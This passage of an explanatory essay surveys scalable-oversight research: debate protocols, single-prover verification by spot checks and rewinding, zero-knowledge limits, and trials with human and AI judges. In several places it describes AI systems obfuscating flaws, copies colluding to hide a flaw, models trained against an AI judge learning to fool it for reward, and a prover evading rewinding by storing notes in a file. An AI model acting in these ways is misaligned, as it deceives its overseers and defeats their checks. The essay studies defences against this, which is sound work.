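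Requiring the prover to know the answer to every subclaim can be just as restrictive. An expert may have good reason, from thousands of earlier cases, to be 90% confident in a diagnosis but be unable to justify it step by step to a layperson. An AI system that has learned from large amounts of data may be in the same position.

The two systems also need similar knowledge. Irving explained in a reply to a reader that the theory treats them as the same model or similar models, and that a much stronger prover could use arguments the estimator can't defend against.

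Barnes, replying to Brown-Cohen and Irving, praised the technical work but didn't think it should change people's minds much about how serious obfuscation is. As she sees it, the problem was always to tell honest arguments from obfuscated ones, since a judge can already avoid being fooled by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. The new protocol doesn't solve the examples from the 2020 work. Her objection is fair for arguments that need every step, but the protocol, unlike simple rejection, rewards a prover for finding a more stable argument.

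### Experiments

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have tested AI debaters on arguments built to hide a flaw from both sides. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) lists obfuscation among the unsolved problems of debate. Much of the empirical work it reviews used reading-comprehension questions, with a judge who saw only short quotes from a text that the debaters had read. When the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate didn't do significantly better than asking the judge directly. Irving has said that experiments since the original debate paper were too weak to detect obfuscation, and that he hoped to see datasets designed to test for it.

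*When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) is the one published attempt to train language models with the new protocol. Guan and Hou used a small model, Llama 3.2 with one billion parameters, as both prover and estimator. The models debated answers to multiple-choice questions about long texts, and two larger commercial models stood in for the overseer. Training ran for up to 100 rounds. In each round, Guan and Hou adjusted the estimator to bring its probabilities closer to the overseer models' verdicts. They updated the prover only every fifth round, which gave the estimator time to adapt, as the theory recommends.

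Neither model learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover's average reward was mostly negative. Versions with three and eight billion parameters also showed no clear improvement. In a sample debate, the subclaims had little to do with the claims they were supposed to support, and the estimator gave almost every claim a probability near 50%.

Guan and Hou attribute this to a mismatch between the incentives in the theory and what training optimises, and say scale isn't the only cause. Their evidence doesn't establish that, because models that can't produce a coherent breakdown haven't really carried out the protocol. Guan and Hou also kept the debates shallow, and didn't build arguments with hidden flaws or measure obfuscation. The experiment shows that the protocol is hard to train with small models, but not whether it would prevent obfuscation if training succeeded.

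Related methods can work at a larger scale. Li and colleagues point out that large-scale training for mathematical reasoning has used one model to criticise a proof and another to criticise the criticism. But errors are easier to find in a written proof than in an argument too long to write down.

### What to check first

Anyone who wants to use debate should first find out how often the challenger can locate a flaw without help. This requires test cases in which the tester knows where the flaw is and neither debater does. Numbers made by multiplying secret primes are easy to produce, but results on them are weak evidence about contracts or code. Old cases whose errors were discovered only later are closer to the real work, but they are valid tests only if the corrections weren't in the systems' training data.

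A challenger that finds the false step among 1,000 in 30 out of 100 debates does far better than guessing. If each debate has the same independent chance of success, nine debates would expose the flaw with a probability of about 95%. Repeating the debate would not expose a flaw that the challenger misses every time for the same reason.

If the challenger does no better than guessing, the tester should ask how many steps would have to be wrong for the conclusion to fail. If at least 50 of the 1,000 steps would have to be wrong, 59 random checks have a 95% chance of finding a wrong step. If one wrong step is enough, debate adds little to random sampling, and the prover should have to supply a more stable argument or one short enough to check in full.

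## Checking one AI system without an opponent

A challenger that could find a flaw may still have no reason to point it out. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) lists what debate assumes: both systems have the right incentives, they are equally able, and one of them argues for the truth. An overseer who doesn't know whether to trust any available AI system has no grounds for the last assumption. Two copies of one model are equally able, but they may have the same reason to hide a flaw. Chen, Kalai and Xi instead ask what a verifier can establish by questioning a single untrusted prover.

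### Why classical interactive proofs don't carry over

In an interactive proof, a prover and a verifier exchange messages until the verifier accepts or rejects a claim. An honest prover must be able to convince the verifier of a true claim, and a dishonest one must almost always fail to convince it of a false claim. The theorem IP = PSPACE shows that every problem in PSPACE has such a proof, but it doesn't relativise, so it doesn't cover computations that query an overseer.

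The proof translates the computation into arithmetic. With 1 for true and 0 for false, "x and y" becomes xy, and "not x" becomes 1 − x. These formulas also have values for other numbers. For example, xy is 15 if x = 3 and y = 5. The verifier uses such numbers because two different polynomials of low degree agree at only a few points, so a lie about a single combination of 0s and 1s shows up at almost every other point. At the end, the verifier evaluates the formula at a random point without the prover's help.

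The verifier can't evaluate a step such as "the lawyer accepts clause 40" at values other than 0 and 1, because nobody has a formula for the lawyer's judgement and the lawyer has no opinion on a clause whose bits are 3s and 5s. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) notes that IP = PSPACE holds with an oracle if the prover and verifier can also query a low-degree extension of the oracle, which gives answers for such values.

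A better-designed protocol can't solve the problem in general. Suppose a contract has 1,024 clauses, and the lawyer is either one who would accept them all or one who would refuse a single clause. With the second lawyer, a dishonest prover can send the same messages that an honest prover would send with the first, so the verifier can't tell the lawyers apart unless it asks about the refused clause. If it always accepts the contract with the first lawyer, it also accepts with the second whenever it doesn't ask about that clause. The refused clause could be any of the 1,024, so the verifier needs at least 683 queries to bring its soundness error below 1/3, however many messages it exchanges with the prover.

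Barbara, Chiesa and Guan proved a general impossibility result in *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM do not Exist* (2025). Their oracle gives random answers, so no answer helps predict another. As Chen and colleagues explain, if the output depends on every answer being correct, the verifier must check every answer. According to *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026), the result holds even if the verifier only has to withstand provers with limited computing power. Debate avoids this limit because an honest challenger names the refused clause.

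### Verdicts that survive a few wrong answers

If the contract has one bad clause, 100 random checks miss it about 90% of the time. Random checking works much better when a single bad clause doesn't decide the outcome.

Suppose the contract passes if at least 922 of its 1,024 clauses (90%) are acceptable, and the prover submits a list of the lawyer's predicted answers. If the lawyer would really accept only 870 clauses, a list that passes the contract must contain at least 52 false answers, which is more than 5%. Each random check has more than a 5% chance of finding a false answer, so the probability that k checks all miss is below 0.95^k. This bound is 32% for 22 checks, which brings the soundness error below 1/3, and 0.99% for 90 checks. A contract with a million clauses would need no more checks, as long as a false verdict still required more than 5% of the answers to be wrong.

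A computation is ε-robust if its output stays the same whenever at most a fraction ε of the oracle's answers change. Spot checks show only that few of the listed answers are wrong, but this is enough to trust the verdict of a robust computation, because so few errors would not change it. The condition resembles the stability that prover-estimator debate requires of arguments.

Robustness can depend on the input as well as the rule. If the lawyer would accept 921 clauses, one false answer is enough to pass the contract, and 90 checks miss it about 91% of the time. Chen and colleagues require robustness for every input, which the 90% rule doesn't meet because some contracts are borderline. Guan and colleagues require it only for the input in question, but the verifier may not know whether that input is borderline. After 90 clean checks, it is safer to conclude that at least 85% of the clauses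 are acceptable. The list marks at least 922 clauses as acceptable, and if at most 5% of its answers are wrong, at least 871 of those clauses are acceptable.

Chen and colleagues argue that robustness is a natural requirement when people give the answers, because people make mistakes and a verdict that a few mistakes can reverse means little. As with stability, tasks that combine many judgements of similar weight are good candidates if the result isn't close, but the original contract rule doesn't qualify.

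Chen and colleagues also suggest making tasks robust through redundancy, by rephrasing questions or by asking several people and taking the majority answer. This makes each judgement more reliable but does little to make the original contract rule robust. Suppose an odd number k of lawyers judge every clause. Reversing the majority on one clause takes at most (k + 1)/2 changed answers out of 1,024k, so the rule tolerates less than 1 wrong answer in 2,048, however large k is. Reaching a soundness error of 1% at that level takes about 9,400 random checks, whereas asking one lawyer about every clause takes 1,024. Chen and colleagues leave open how to formalise redundancy and which realistic oversight tasks are robust.

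### Proving that the answers lead to the verdict

The verifier can easily count the predicted acceptances under the 90% rule, but other computations process the answers in ways that the verifier has no time to repeat. The prover might also change its list once it knows which entries the verifier wants to see.

Chen and colleagues deal with this through an interactive proof of proximity, in which the verifier reads only a few entries of a long list. The verifier almost always rejects if more than a fraction ε of the entries would have to change for the claim to be true, but it may accept a list that is nearly right. When the queries are non-adaptive, the protocol works like this:

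1. The prover carries out the whole computation and lists every query with its answer. It then takes part in a proof of proximity that this list leads to the output 1. At the end, the verifier names the entries it wants to read.
2. The prover sends those entries, and the verifier puts each of these queries to the overseer to check the answer.
3. The prover proves that the computation really makes these queries at those places. An ordinary interactive proof is enough for this, because the choice of queries doesn't depend on the overseer's answers.

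If the correct output is 0, robustness ensures that the true list is far from every list that leads to 1. The proof of proximity therefore almost always fails on entries from the true list, and steps 2 and 3 keep the prover from sending any other entries.

The number of queries grows as 1/ε and doesn't depend on how many answers the computation uses. The verifier's own work does. Leaving aside constants, logarithms and the length of a query, it grows as

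εℓD + 1/ε + n,

where ℓ is the number of answers, D the number of layers in the circuit that represents the computation, and n the length of the input. For a million answers and ε = 5%, the first term is 50,000D. The verifier can reduce this by treating the computation as less robust than it is. With ε = 0.1%, the first term falls to 1,000D, but 1/ε rises from 20 to 1,000.

### Queries that depend on earlier answers

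Adaptive queries make step 3 harder. Suppose the lawyer's answers about the contract's definitions determine which clauses the computation queries next. An ordinary interactive proof can't show that the prover listed the right clauses, because the correct list now depends on the lawyer's judgement.

The prover could give another proof of proximity to show that the second round of queries follows from the first round of answers. But this part of the computation might not be robust even if the final verdict is. Several lists of answers close to the true first round may lead to different second rounds of queries, and the prover could choose among them after seeing which entries the verifier requests.

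To prevent this, the prover in Chen and colleagues' protocol has to send a checksum of each round's list at the start. Two different lists can't have the same checksum if both are close to the true list, so the checksum commits the prover to at most one such list. For a list of yes-or-no answers with at most one error, the number of yeses and the sum of their positions are enough. If the prover changes answer 40 from no to yes, the count goes up by 1 and the sum by 40. Changing answer 41 instead gives the same count but a different sum. To allow for more errors, the protocol uses checksums from error-correcting codes, which get longer as the number of permitted errors grows.

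With d rounds of queries, the verifier's work and the number of queries both grow by a factor of about d. Robustness is also harder to achieve, because one wrong early answer can change every later query and still counts as only one error. The search for a payment limit among 1,024 possibilities isn't robust, since one wrong answer out of ten is enough to give the wrong limit.

A cryptographic version takes the verifier much less work. The prover sends a short fingerprint of its whole list, computed with a hash function, and proves that it knows a list with this fingerprint that leads to the output 1. The verifier then picks 2/ε entries at random (40 for ε = 5%) and checks them with the overseer. The verifier's work depends mainly on the length of the input and the number of entries it checks. But the guarantee holds only against provers that lack the computing power to find two lists with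 the same fingerprint, and the soundness error of a single run is only proven to be at most 1/2. Guan and colleagues doubt that it is wise to base AI oversight on cryptographic assumptions while AI is bringing those assumptions under increasing scrutiny.

### One query to a low-degree oracle

Chen and colleagues have another protocol that makes only one query and doesn't require robustness. It works for low-degree oracles, whose answers are the values of a low-degree polynomial over a finite field (a finite set of numbers with its own addition and multiplication).

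The prover finds a polynomial G whose value at i is the computation's i-th query, and a polynomial F for the answers, so that F(z) = O(G(z)) for every z. It commits to both cryptographically and proves that the computation outputs 1 with these queries and answers. The verifier picks a random number u, gets G(u) and F(u) from the prover, and queries the oracle once to check that F(u) = O(G(u)).

If the prover has falsified even one answer, F and O(G) are different polynomials. They agree at no more than S · r points, where S is the size of the computation and r the degree of the oracle. With S = 2^20, r = 2^10 and a field of 2^128 numbers, the probability that u is one of those points is at most 2^−98.

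This doesn't let a lawyer approve a contract with one answer. The number u almost never stands for a real query, so G(u) usually doesn't correspond to a question that a person could understand. Chen and colleagues suggest using databases such as the web, because any database has a low-degree extension. But the verifier needs a trustworthy way to calculate values of that extension, and a single value generally depends on every entry in the database. The guarantee also holds only against provers with limited computing power. The paper presents the result as a first step towards handling oracles that a simple machine-learning model could learn.

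### Restoring an earlier state

Checksums and fingerprints stop a prover from changing its list during questioning. Guan and colleagues instead do this with what they call rewinding, in which a verifier who controls the machine an AI system runs on saves the system's state and restores it later.

Suppose the system has completed its list, and the verifier saves the system's state and asks for entry 40. If the verifier then asked for entry 700, the system could make up an entry that fits its first answer. So the verifier restores the saved state before asking for entry 700. The system then has no record of the first question, so its answer can depend only on the saved state and the number 700. Every entry therefore has one fixed value, as if the system had written out the whole list before any questioning. Cross-examination in debate achieves much the same with separate copies of a debater.

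The fixed entries can still be false, so the verifier also needs spot checks. In the full protocol, the prover records the whole computation in an error-correcting code but never sends the full record. The verifier reads a few places in it to check that it is close to a valid record with the claimed output. It then compares a random sample of (ln 6)/ε recorded answers, rounded up, with the overseer's answers.

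For ε = 5%, this takes 36 queries and gives a soundness error of at most 1/3. Spot checks alone would need 22, but the protocol must also allow for errors in its other parts. Running the protocol five times, for 180 queries in total, reduces the error to below 1%.

The table compares the resources required for a fixed soundness error, ignoring constants, logarithms and query length. The output has length m.

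| Protocol | Condition | Queries | Verifier's time | Withstands provers with unlimited computing power? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of proximity, non-adaptive queries | Robust computation | 1/ε | εℓD + 1/ε + n | Yes |
| Proofs of proximity with checksums, d rounds | Robust computation | d/ε | d(εℓD + 1/ε + n) | Yes |
| Fingerprint of the list | Robust computation | 1/ε | 1/ε + n | No |
| Polynomials | Low-degree oracle | 1 | n | No |
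| Rewinding | Robust computation, prover can't remember past a restore | 1/ε | n + m + 1/ε | Yes |

The time for rewinding doesn't include a preparatory step in which the verifier reads the description of the circuit. This step takes time roughly proportional to the circuit's size, but the verifier needs to do it only once for any number of inputs. The prover's time grows in proportion to the size of the computation.

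The guarantee fails if the system can store anything outside the saved state. For example, it could write a file noting that the verifier has asked about entry 40, and read that file after the restore. The verifier therefore has to cut the system off from files, networks and other programs, or restore those as well. This is more realistic for a developer testing a model on its own hardware than for a customer who uses the model over the internet.

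The overseer can also act as a memory outside the system. If the system can consult a lawyer who remembers the verifier's earlier questions, the lawyer's replies could reveal those questions. The theorem excludes this by treating the overseer as an oracle, a fixed function whose answers don't depend on earlier queries. The saved state must also include any random numbers the system uses. Guan and colleagues don't count the work of saving and restoring the state, but restoring a real model requires copying its state each time.

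### An experiment with handwritten digits

Guan and colleagues tested the protocol on a task based on the digit experiment from the 2018 debate paper. The oracle was a classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. It identified the digit correctly for 59.4% of random selections of six pixels. For a given image and a candidate digit, the computation queried the classifier on many such selections and output 1 if the classifier chose that digit for more than half of them.

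For between 2^8 (256) and 2^26 (about 67 million) selections, the verifier made a median of 74 to 80 queries, typically about 76, with a soundness error of at most 2^−40, or less than one in a trillion. With 2^26 selections, the verifier finished in 1.9 milliseconds, compared with 15.5 milliseconds for running the computation directly. The prover took about 0.9 seconds, roughly 60 times as long as the direct computation. The verifier accepted every run with an honest prover, as it should. The bound on soundness error was proved mathematically rather than measured by testing provers that tried to cheat.

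So few queries are enough only because the computation was very robust. The researchers used the smallest number of checks t for which

(1 − ε)^t ≤ 2^−41.

For t = 76, this gives an ε of about 31%, in line with the reported median robustness of 0.30 to 0.32. For a typical image, the classifier must therefore have named the right digit for at least about 81% of the selections. For the same soundness error, a computation with ε = 5% would need 555 checks, and one with ε = 1% would need 2,828. The researchers also chose images on which the computation was robust, taking the first 50 for which it accepted the right digit with 256 selections and had an ε of at least 1/8.

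The verifier didn't need a prover for this task because, as Guan and colleagues acknowledge, it could have estimated the majority itself by sampling about as many selections. The experiment therefore measures the resources the protocol uses but doesn't show a task on which it saves queries. Guan and colleagues expect the protocol to be useful when a computation processes the answers further or uses them to choose later queries.

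A second experiment measured how much rewinding speeds up the prover. It used an existing proof system for a standard hash function, a computation that consults no oracle. The prover ran 1.8 to 2.1 times as fast with rewinding in place of cryptographic commitments. Part of the gain came from a lower security setting, which is acceptable because a cheating prover has only one attempt per run and can't retry in secret.

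All these protocols require the verifier to have a description of the computation, even if it lacks the resources to carry the computation out. Chen and colleagues leave open how to check a task that nobody knows how to describe this way. For the contract, the description is a short rule about clauses, but there may be no such description for an AI system's scientific judgement.

### Checking work on confidential data

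Sometimes the verifier isn't allowed to see the material that an AI system worked from. For example, a company might claim that its AI system has designed a molecule that passes certain laboratory tests. A possible business partner wants to check this, but the company wants to keep the molecule's structure secret. A proof is zero-knowledge if the verifier learns nothing from it except that the claim is true.

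Chiesa and colleagues prove that this isn't possible for every computation with an oracle, even if the verifier can spend more time than the computation takes. They also rule out a weaker kind of privacy, in which the verifier may learn something about the molecule but not enough to identify it or find another that passes. The result applies in the random oracle model, where the oracle's answers are independent random bits.

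To see why, picture a table with a row for every possible molecule and a column for every test. The company claims that some molecule passes every test. If none does, a dishonest company can pick a molecule at random and behave exactly as an honest one would if that molecule had passed. The partner receives the same messages either way, so it can discover the lie only by asking for one of that molecule's test results, which requires submitting the molecule's structure. A partner who reliably rejects false claims must therefore also learn the structure when the claim is true.

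Debate has the same limitation. If both debaters know the molecule, a dishonest debater can tell the judge what it is. If only the defender knows it, the challenger and the judge together are in the same position as the partner.

The theorem rules out a method that works for every oracle. A private check might still exist for a particular set of real laboratory tests, because similar molecules often behave alike and the results therefore aren't independent random bits. But robustness doesn't ensure privacy, because even a single spot check can reveal the whole structure.

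Chiesa and colleagues also describe a way round the problem. The laboratory digitally signs each query together with its result. The company's AI system keeps the signed results private and proves in zero knowledge that it holds a molecule and a set of validly signed results that support the claim. The partner can check the proof quickly without querying the laboratory. The method requires only a hash function for which nobody can find two inputs with the same output, an assumption that is also enough to build secure signatures. The partner also has to trust the laboratory to sign only genuine results and to keep its signing key secret, and the laboratory still sees every molecule it tests.

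Signatures could also replace the honest opponent or the robust computation when privacy isn't a concern. This saves the verifier's time but not the overseer's. In the contract example, the lawyer would have to judge and sign all 1,024 clauses before the system could prove them acceptable. Any number of clients could then check the claim without asking the lawyer again.

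## Allowing for overseers who answer wrongly

A digital signature proves that the lawyer accepted a clause, but the lawyer may have misread it. The basic model can't represent such a mistake, because O(z) is whatever the overseer answers. To count mistakes, we need a second function h that gives the right answer to each question. For a factual question, h(z) is the true answer. For a contract clause, it might be what the lawyer would decide with unlimited time and advice. The overseer makes a mistake on z if O(z) differs from h(z).

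The harm from overseers' wrong answers depends on whether their mistakes are independent, as well as on the error rate. Asking several times largely cancels out independent mistakes but leaves the ones that people share.

### Independent mistakes

Suppose the overseer answers wrongly 10% of the time and every answer is an independent draw, as Holland and colleagues assume. If we ask five times and take the majority, the result is wrong only if at least three answers are wrong. The probability of this is

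10 × 0.1^3 × 0.9^2 + 5 × 0.1^4 × 0.9 + 0.1^5 ≈ 0.0086,

or about 0.9%. Asking three times gives 2.8%, and asking eleven times gives 0.03%.

The number of times we need to ask about each clause depends on how many verdicts have to be right. An acceptable contract passes only if all 1,024 majority verdicts are right. With five answers per clause, about nine clauses get the wrong verdict, so the contract will almost certainly fail. To give it at least a 95% chance of passing, we need fifteen answers per clause, or 15,360 queries. If a debate ends with a single disputed clause, five lawyers can judge that clause in five queries.

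Repetition helps only if most answers are right. If 60% of lawyers misjudge a clause, the majority of five is wrong 68% of the time, and the majority of 101 about 98% of the time.

### Mistakes that people share

Two groups of lawyers can have the same 10% error rate for different reasons. In the first group, each lawyer independently misjudges each clause with a probability of 10%. In the second, all the lawyers learned the same outdated rule, so they all misjudge the same tenth of the clauses. A majority vote of five lawyers from the first group is wrong on about 0.9% of the clauses. In the second group, a majority vote is wrong on 10%, even with a thousand lawyers.

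Most real groups probably fall in between. Suppose one clause in twenty contains a trap that nine lawyers in ten miss, and lawyers misjudge the remaining clauses 5.8% of the time. The average error rate is 10% again. A majority vote of five lawyers is wrong on about 5.1% of the clauses, and larger groups stay at about 5% because most of their members still miss the trap.

Lawyers who share every misconception agree even when they are wrong, so a better test than agreement is to count how often two lawyers are both wrong on questions with known answers. If each lawyer is wrong on 10% of the questions, both will be wrong on 1% of them when their mistakes are independent and on 10% when their mistakes are fully shared.

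People who share no misconception can still make the same mistake if they all read the same persuasively framed argument. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people each judged one debate about who committed the crime in a detective story. Changing how one side presented its case moved the judges towards that side by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether or not that side was right. The uncertainty is large, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.9 to 14.2 points. The study used only framings that had already swayed at least one AI judge, so ordinary arguments may have less effect.

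A shift of this size can turn a useful vote into a harmful one. Suppose 55% of judges would choose the right answer, and a framing that favours the wrong answer reduces this to 46.4%. The majority of 101 judges would be right about 84% of the time without the framing and about 23% of the time with it.

### Opponents and training look for mistakes

Shared mistakes do even more damage if someone can predict them. Suppose every clause in the contract is good, but the lawyer would wrongly refuse ten of them. A random check picks one of those ten about 1% of the time. A challenger trying to win a debate can pick one every time, and a panel of lawyers who share the mistake won't correct it. The debate protocol for random answers has the same limitation, because it measures how often people say yes, not whether yes is the right answer.

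Training can also search for an overseer's mistakes. If one wrong answer in 1,000 fools the overseer, a system that tries 1,000 wrong answers at random has a 63% chance of finding one that does, and a 95% chance with 3,000 attempts. Once it finds one, training rewards the system for giving more answers like it. In a post on the paper *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that systems trained against an AI judge learn to fool it into giving high rewards, and that adding a debate opponent reduces this. In RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), an AI judge replaces the human rater.

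### Two ways a check can fail

*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) gives guarantees that allow for the person's mistakes. In the debate and single-prover protocols described earlier, the verifier is an algorithm that queries a person, and the person's judgement defines what is correct. In this paper, the person is the verifier, who questions one AI system and may carry out a check wrongly. The system's claim must be definitely true or false, so the guarantees don't cover matters of taste or contested judgements.

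Their example is an AI system that draws up a conference timetable and claims it has no conflicts. The organiser lists every requirement, such as that no speaker has two sessions at once. In each round, the organiser picks one requirement at random, asks the system for the relevant entries and compares them with the records. If a speaker called Lee has a keynote from 10:00 to 10:30 and a panel from 10:15 to 10:45, the timetable should fail the check. But it can still pass a round if the organiser picks a different requirement or misreads the times.

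The model represents these two possibilities with separate bounds. Let q be the greatest probability that a false claim passes a check that the person carries out correctly. Let c be the least probability that the person does carry it out correctly. A check exposes a false claim if the person makes no mistake and the check covers the fault, which has a probability of at least c(1 − q). A false claim therefore passes with a probability of at most

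1 − c(1 − q).

The bound assumes the worst case, in which the claim passes every check that the person gets wrong. If q = 1/3 and c = 0.9, the bound is 0.4.

The person keeps a running score, which starts at 1. Each passed check divides the score by this bound, which here means multiplying it by 2.5. The person accepts the claim once the score reaches 1/δ, where δ is the risk they are willing to take of accepting a false claim. For δ = 5%, the score has to reach 20, which takes four passed checks. The person rejects the claim if any check fails or time runs out. Zhang and colleagues prove that the probability of ever accepting a false claim is at most δ, even if the AI system adapts its answers to the earlier checks.

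### The price of more checks

Every extra check gives the person another chance to fail a true claim by mistake. The table uses the 0.4 bound for false claims and a 10% chance of failing a true claim at each check.

| Checks that must all pass | False claims accepted, at most | True claims rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 10% |
| 2 | 16% | 19% |
| 3 | 6.4% | 27% |
| 5 | 1.0% | 41% |
| 10 | 0.01% | 65% |

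Five checks reduce the risk of accepting a false claim to about 1%, but they also reject about 41% of true claims, because 0.9^5 is about 0.59. If the AI system's answers are also unusable 5% of the time, the review could reject up to 54% of true claims.

Sometimes no number of checks keeps both kinds of error low enough. The reviewer in the table needs at least four checks to accept at most 5% of false claims, but can make no more than two if they are to reject at most 20% of true claims. The reviewer then has to become more reliable. In another example from the paper, q is 0.2, and the reviewer's reliability starts at 98.5% and falls by 0.1 percentage points per round. Any review of two to eleven checks then accepts at most 10% of false claims and rejects at most 20% of true ones.

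It would also help to accept claims that fail a few checks. With the probabilities in the table, a reviewer who makes ten checks and accepts the claim if at least eight pass would accept at most 1.2% of false claims and reject only 7% of true ones. Zhang and colleagues' protocol doesn't allow this, because it rejects a claim at the first failed check. That makes sense if a failed check proves the claim is false, but here one check in ten may fail because of the reviewer's error.

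No acceptance rule can make up for checks that rarely find anything. A timetable for ten sessions has 100 requirements. If one of them fails, a random check picks it only 1% of the time. With c = 0.9, the organiser needs 332 passed checks to reduce the risk of accepting the faulty timetable to 5%. If the organiser also wrongly fails one check in ten, a timetable without conflicts has less than one chance in a quadrillion of passing all 332. For a contract with one bad clause among 1,024, the reviewer would need about 3,400 passed checks to reduce the risk to 5%. It is better to go through the whole list once and then recheck any requirement that seems to fail.

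Smaller checks are useful when the whole task is hard to do accurately. A person can check a claimed product of two large matrices (tables of numbers) by redoing the multiplication or by using a random test that catches a wrong result at least half the time. Zhang and colleagues assume that a person with a fixed amount of effort redoes the multiplication correctly 93.8% of the time, which leaves a risk of up to 6.2% of accepting a wrong result. Five random tests reduce the maximum risk to 3.3% and still accept a correct result at least 91% of the time. But these figures depend on the assumed difficulty of each task. If the full multiplication is assumed to be half as difficult, its maximum risk falls to 3.4%.

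### When average reliability misleads

The guarantee doesn't require independent checks, but c must hold in every round, whatever has happened before. A shared or lasting mistake violates this condition. Suppose nine organisers in ten always compare times correctly, and the tenth misunderstands the rule and passes everything. On average, organisers carry out 90% of checks correctly. With q = 1/3, though, a false claim passes five checks with a probability of up to

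0.9 × (1/3)^5 + 0.1 ≈ 10.4%,

which is about ten times the 1% in the table. Zhang and colleagues themselves say that an average across people, rounds or tasks doesn't establish c. The AI system could also present accurate records in a way that makes mistakes more likely, and c has to hold in that case too. How reliably people carry out such checks remains to be measured.

A single error rate also doesn't distinguish wrong acceptances from wrong refusals. *Can we trust the judge*, a proposal on an online forum, suggests modelling debate judges with signal detection theory, which treats the ability to tell good cases from bad and the readiness to say yes as separate quantities. A lawyer who wrongly refuses 1% of good clauses will almost certainly reject the contract after a full reading, even if it is acceptable. One who never refuses a good clause but accepts 1% of bad ones will catch a lone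 bad clause 99% of the time.

### Trials with human judges

Several trials have compared debate with a single adviser, which argues for one answer and has no opponent. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used reading-comprehension questions like those described earlier, about short stories that only the debaters had read. Nineteen people, twelve of them from a university debating team, took turns as debaters and judges. When GPT-4 played the debaters or the adviser, debate had no advantage over the adviser.

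Two 2024 trials with AI debaters shaped later work. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) summarises both. Khan and colleagues found that debate between strong models helped weaker judges who couldn't see the source text. When the debaters had no information hidden from the judge, Kenton and colleagues found no consistent benefit over letting the judge answer directly.

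More recent trials test judges who start with their own beliefs. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) had people assess factual claims about COVID-19 before and after a debate or a conversation with one adviser. Carro and colleagues recruited 507 people online for five set-ups, including debates, a single adviser and group discussions. The questions were about ten little-known scientific and technological developments. About half of the judges started with a wrong general belief about the topic, for example that supersonic airliners had never existed. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then debated a more specific question in three short turns each.

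| Trial | Judges' accuracy with debate | Judges' accuracy with a single adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | 84% | 74% |
| *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* | 63.2% before, 70.1% after | 61.4% before, 60.0% after |
| Carro and colleagues | 41.3% before, 57.6% after | 51.3% before, 48.8% after |

Debate did better in all three trials, but the size of its advantage is uncertain. In Carro and colleagues' trial, the debate group happened to start ten points below the adviser group and finished nine points above it. With roughly 100 people in each group, that final difference could easily be due to chance.

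The adviser in these comparisons is also unusually untrustworthy. Michael and colleagues assigned it the wrong answer half the time, and Carro and colleagues had it argue for each of the two answers in separate runs. A judge who always believed this adviser would be right 50% of the time, compared with 90% for an adviser that is right nine times in ten. The trials therefore show the danger of an adviser that might argue for any answer, right or wrong. In the COVID-19 trial, the accuracy of judges who started with mainstream views fell from 65.5% to 52.6% when the adviser disagreed with them. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes a 2024 result in which judges agreed more often with stronger advisers and became less accurate.

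Carro and colleagues also tested whether groups do better. When they combined individual answers into votes weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting people discuss the debate afterwards didn't raise accuracy further. These gains are modest, but voting improves accuracy slowly even when judges make independent mistakes. If each judge is right 61% of the time, a majority of three is right 66% of the time, and it takes about 55 judges to reach 95%. Selecting the most confident judges didn't solve the problem either, because those with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100 were right 75% of the time but made up only 28% of the judges.

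### Trials with weaker AI judges

If an AI system can stand in for the human judge, experiments are easier to repeat. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested debate this way on 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles, for which software can determine the right answer. A stronger model proposed a solution and argued for it, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was right. In the comparison condition, the judge heard only the proposer. This is a fairer baseline than an adviser with an assigned answer, because the proposer defends a solution it has found itself.

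The critic helped in three of five pairings of models. In those, the judge accepted wrong solutions less often, by 7 to 10 percentage points, and rejected hardly any more correct ones. In all three, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge checked the critic's objections rather than just summarising them. Neither was true in the other two pairings. These two conditions may plausibly explain when a critic helps, but five pairings are too few to establish a reliable rule. Letting the two sides reply to each other made no measurable difference, so a single critique gave most of the benefit.

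Carro and colleagues found mixed results when AI models judged their debates. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while the much smaller Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although the decline wasn't statistically significant. Unlike the human judges, the large models usually answered correctly before the debate, so they had little room to improve.

The same researchers also created shared mistakes on purpose by instructing some copies of Claude Sonnet 4 to start with a correct belief and others with a wrong one. They put these copies on panels where one belief had a majority of one. A majority vote preserved the mistake if most of the panel shared it. After the debate, panels of three were right 53.8% of the time and panels of seven 56.3%, a difference that could be due to chance. Discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% for seven-judge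 panels drawn from five different models, but it didn't help panels of copies of one model. The mixed panels also had different demographic profiles in their instructions, so it isn't clear that the choice of models caused the improvement.

Zhang and colleagues simulated their own kind of review by having Claude Haiku 4.5 question the stronger Sonnet 4.6 about its answers to 198 difficult science questions. Haiku accepted 67% of the correct initial answers and 15% of the wrong ones without change. On 513 harder questions from the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam, it accepted 25% of the correct answers and 32% of the wrong ones, so its approval was no longer evidence that an answer was right. Haiku followed neither the prescribed checks nor the acceptance rule, so these figures don't measure q or c. They do show that a reviewer that works reasonably well on one set of questions can become useless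 on a harder set.

More debate can partly compensate for a weak judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a deliberately weakened judge that heard an extra rebuttal nearly matched the accuracy reached with the normal judge and no rebuttal.

### Treating a person as an oracle

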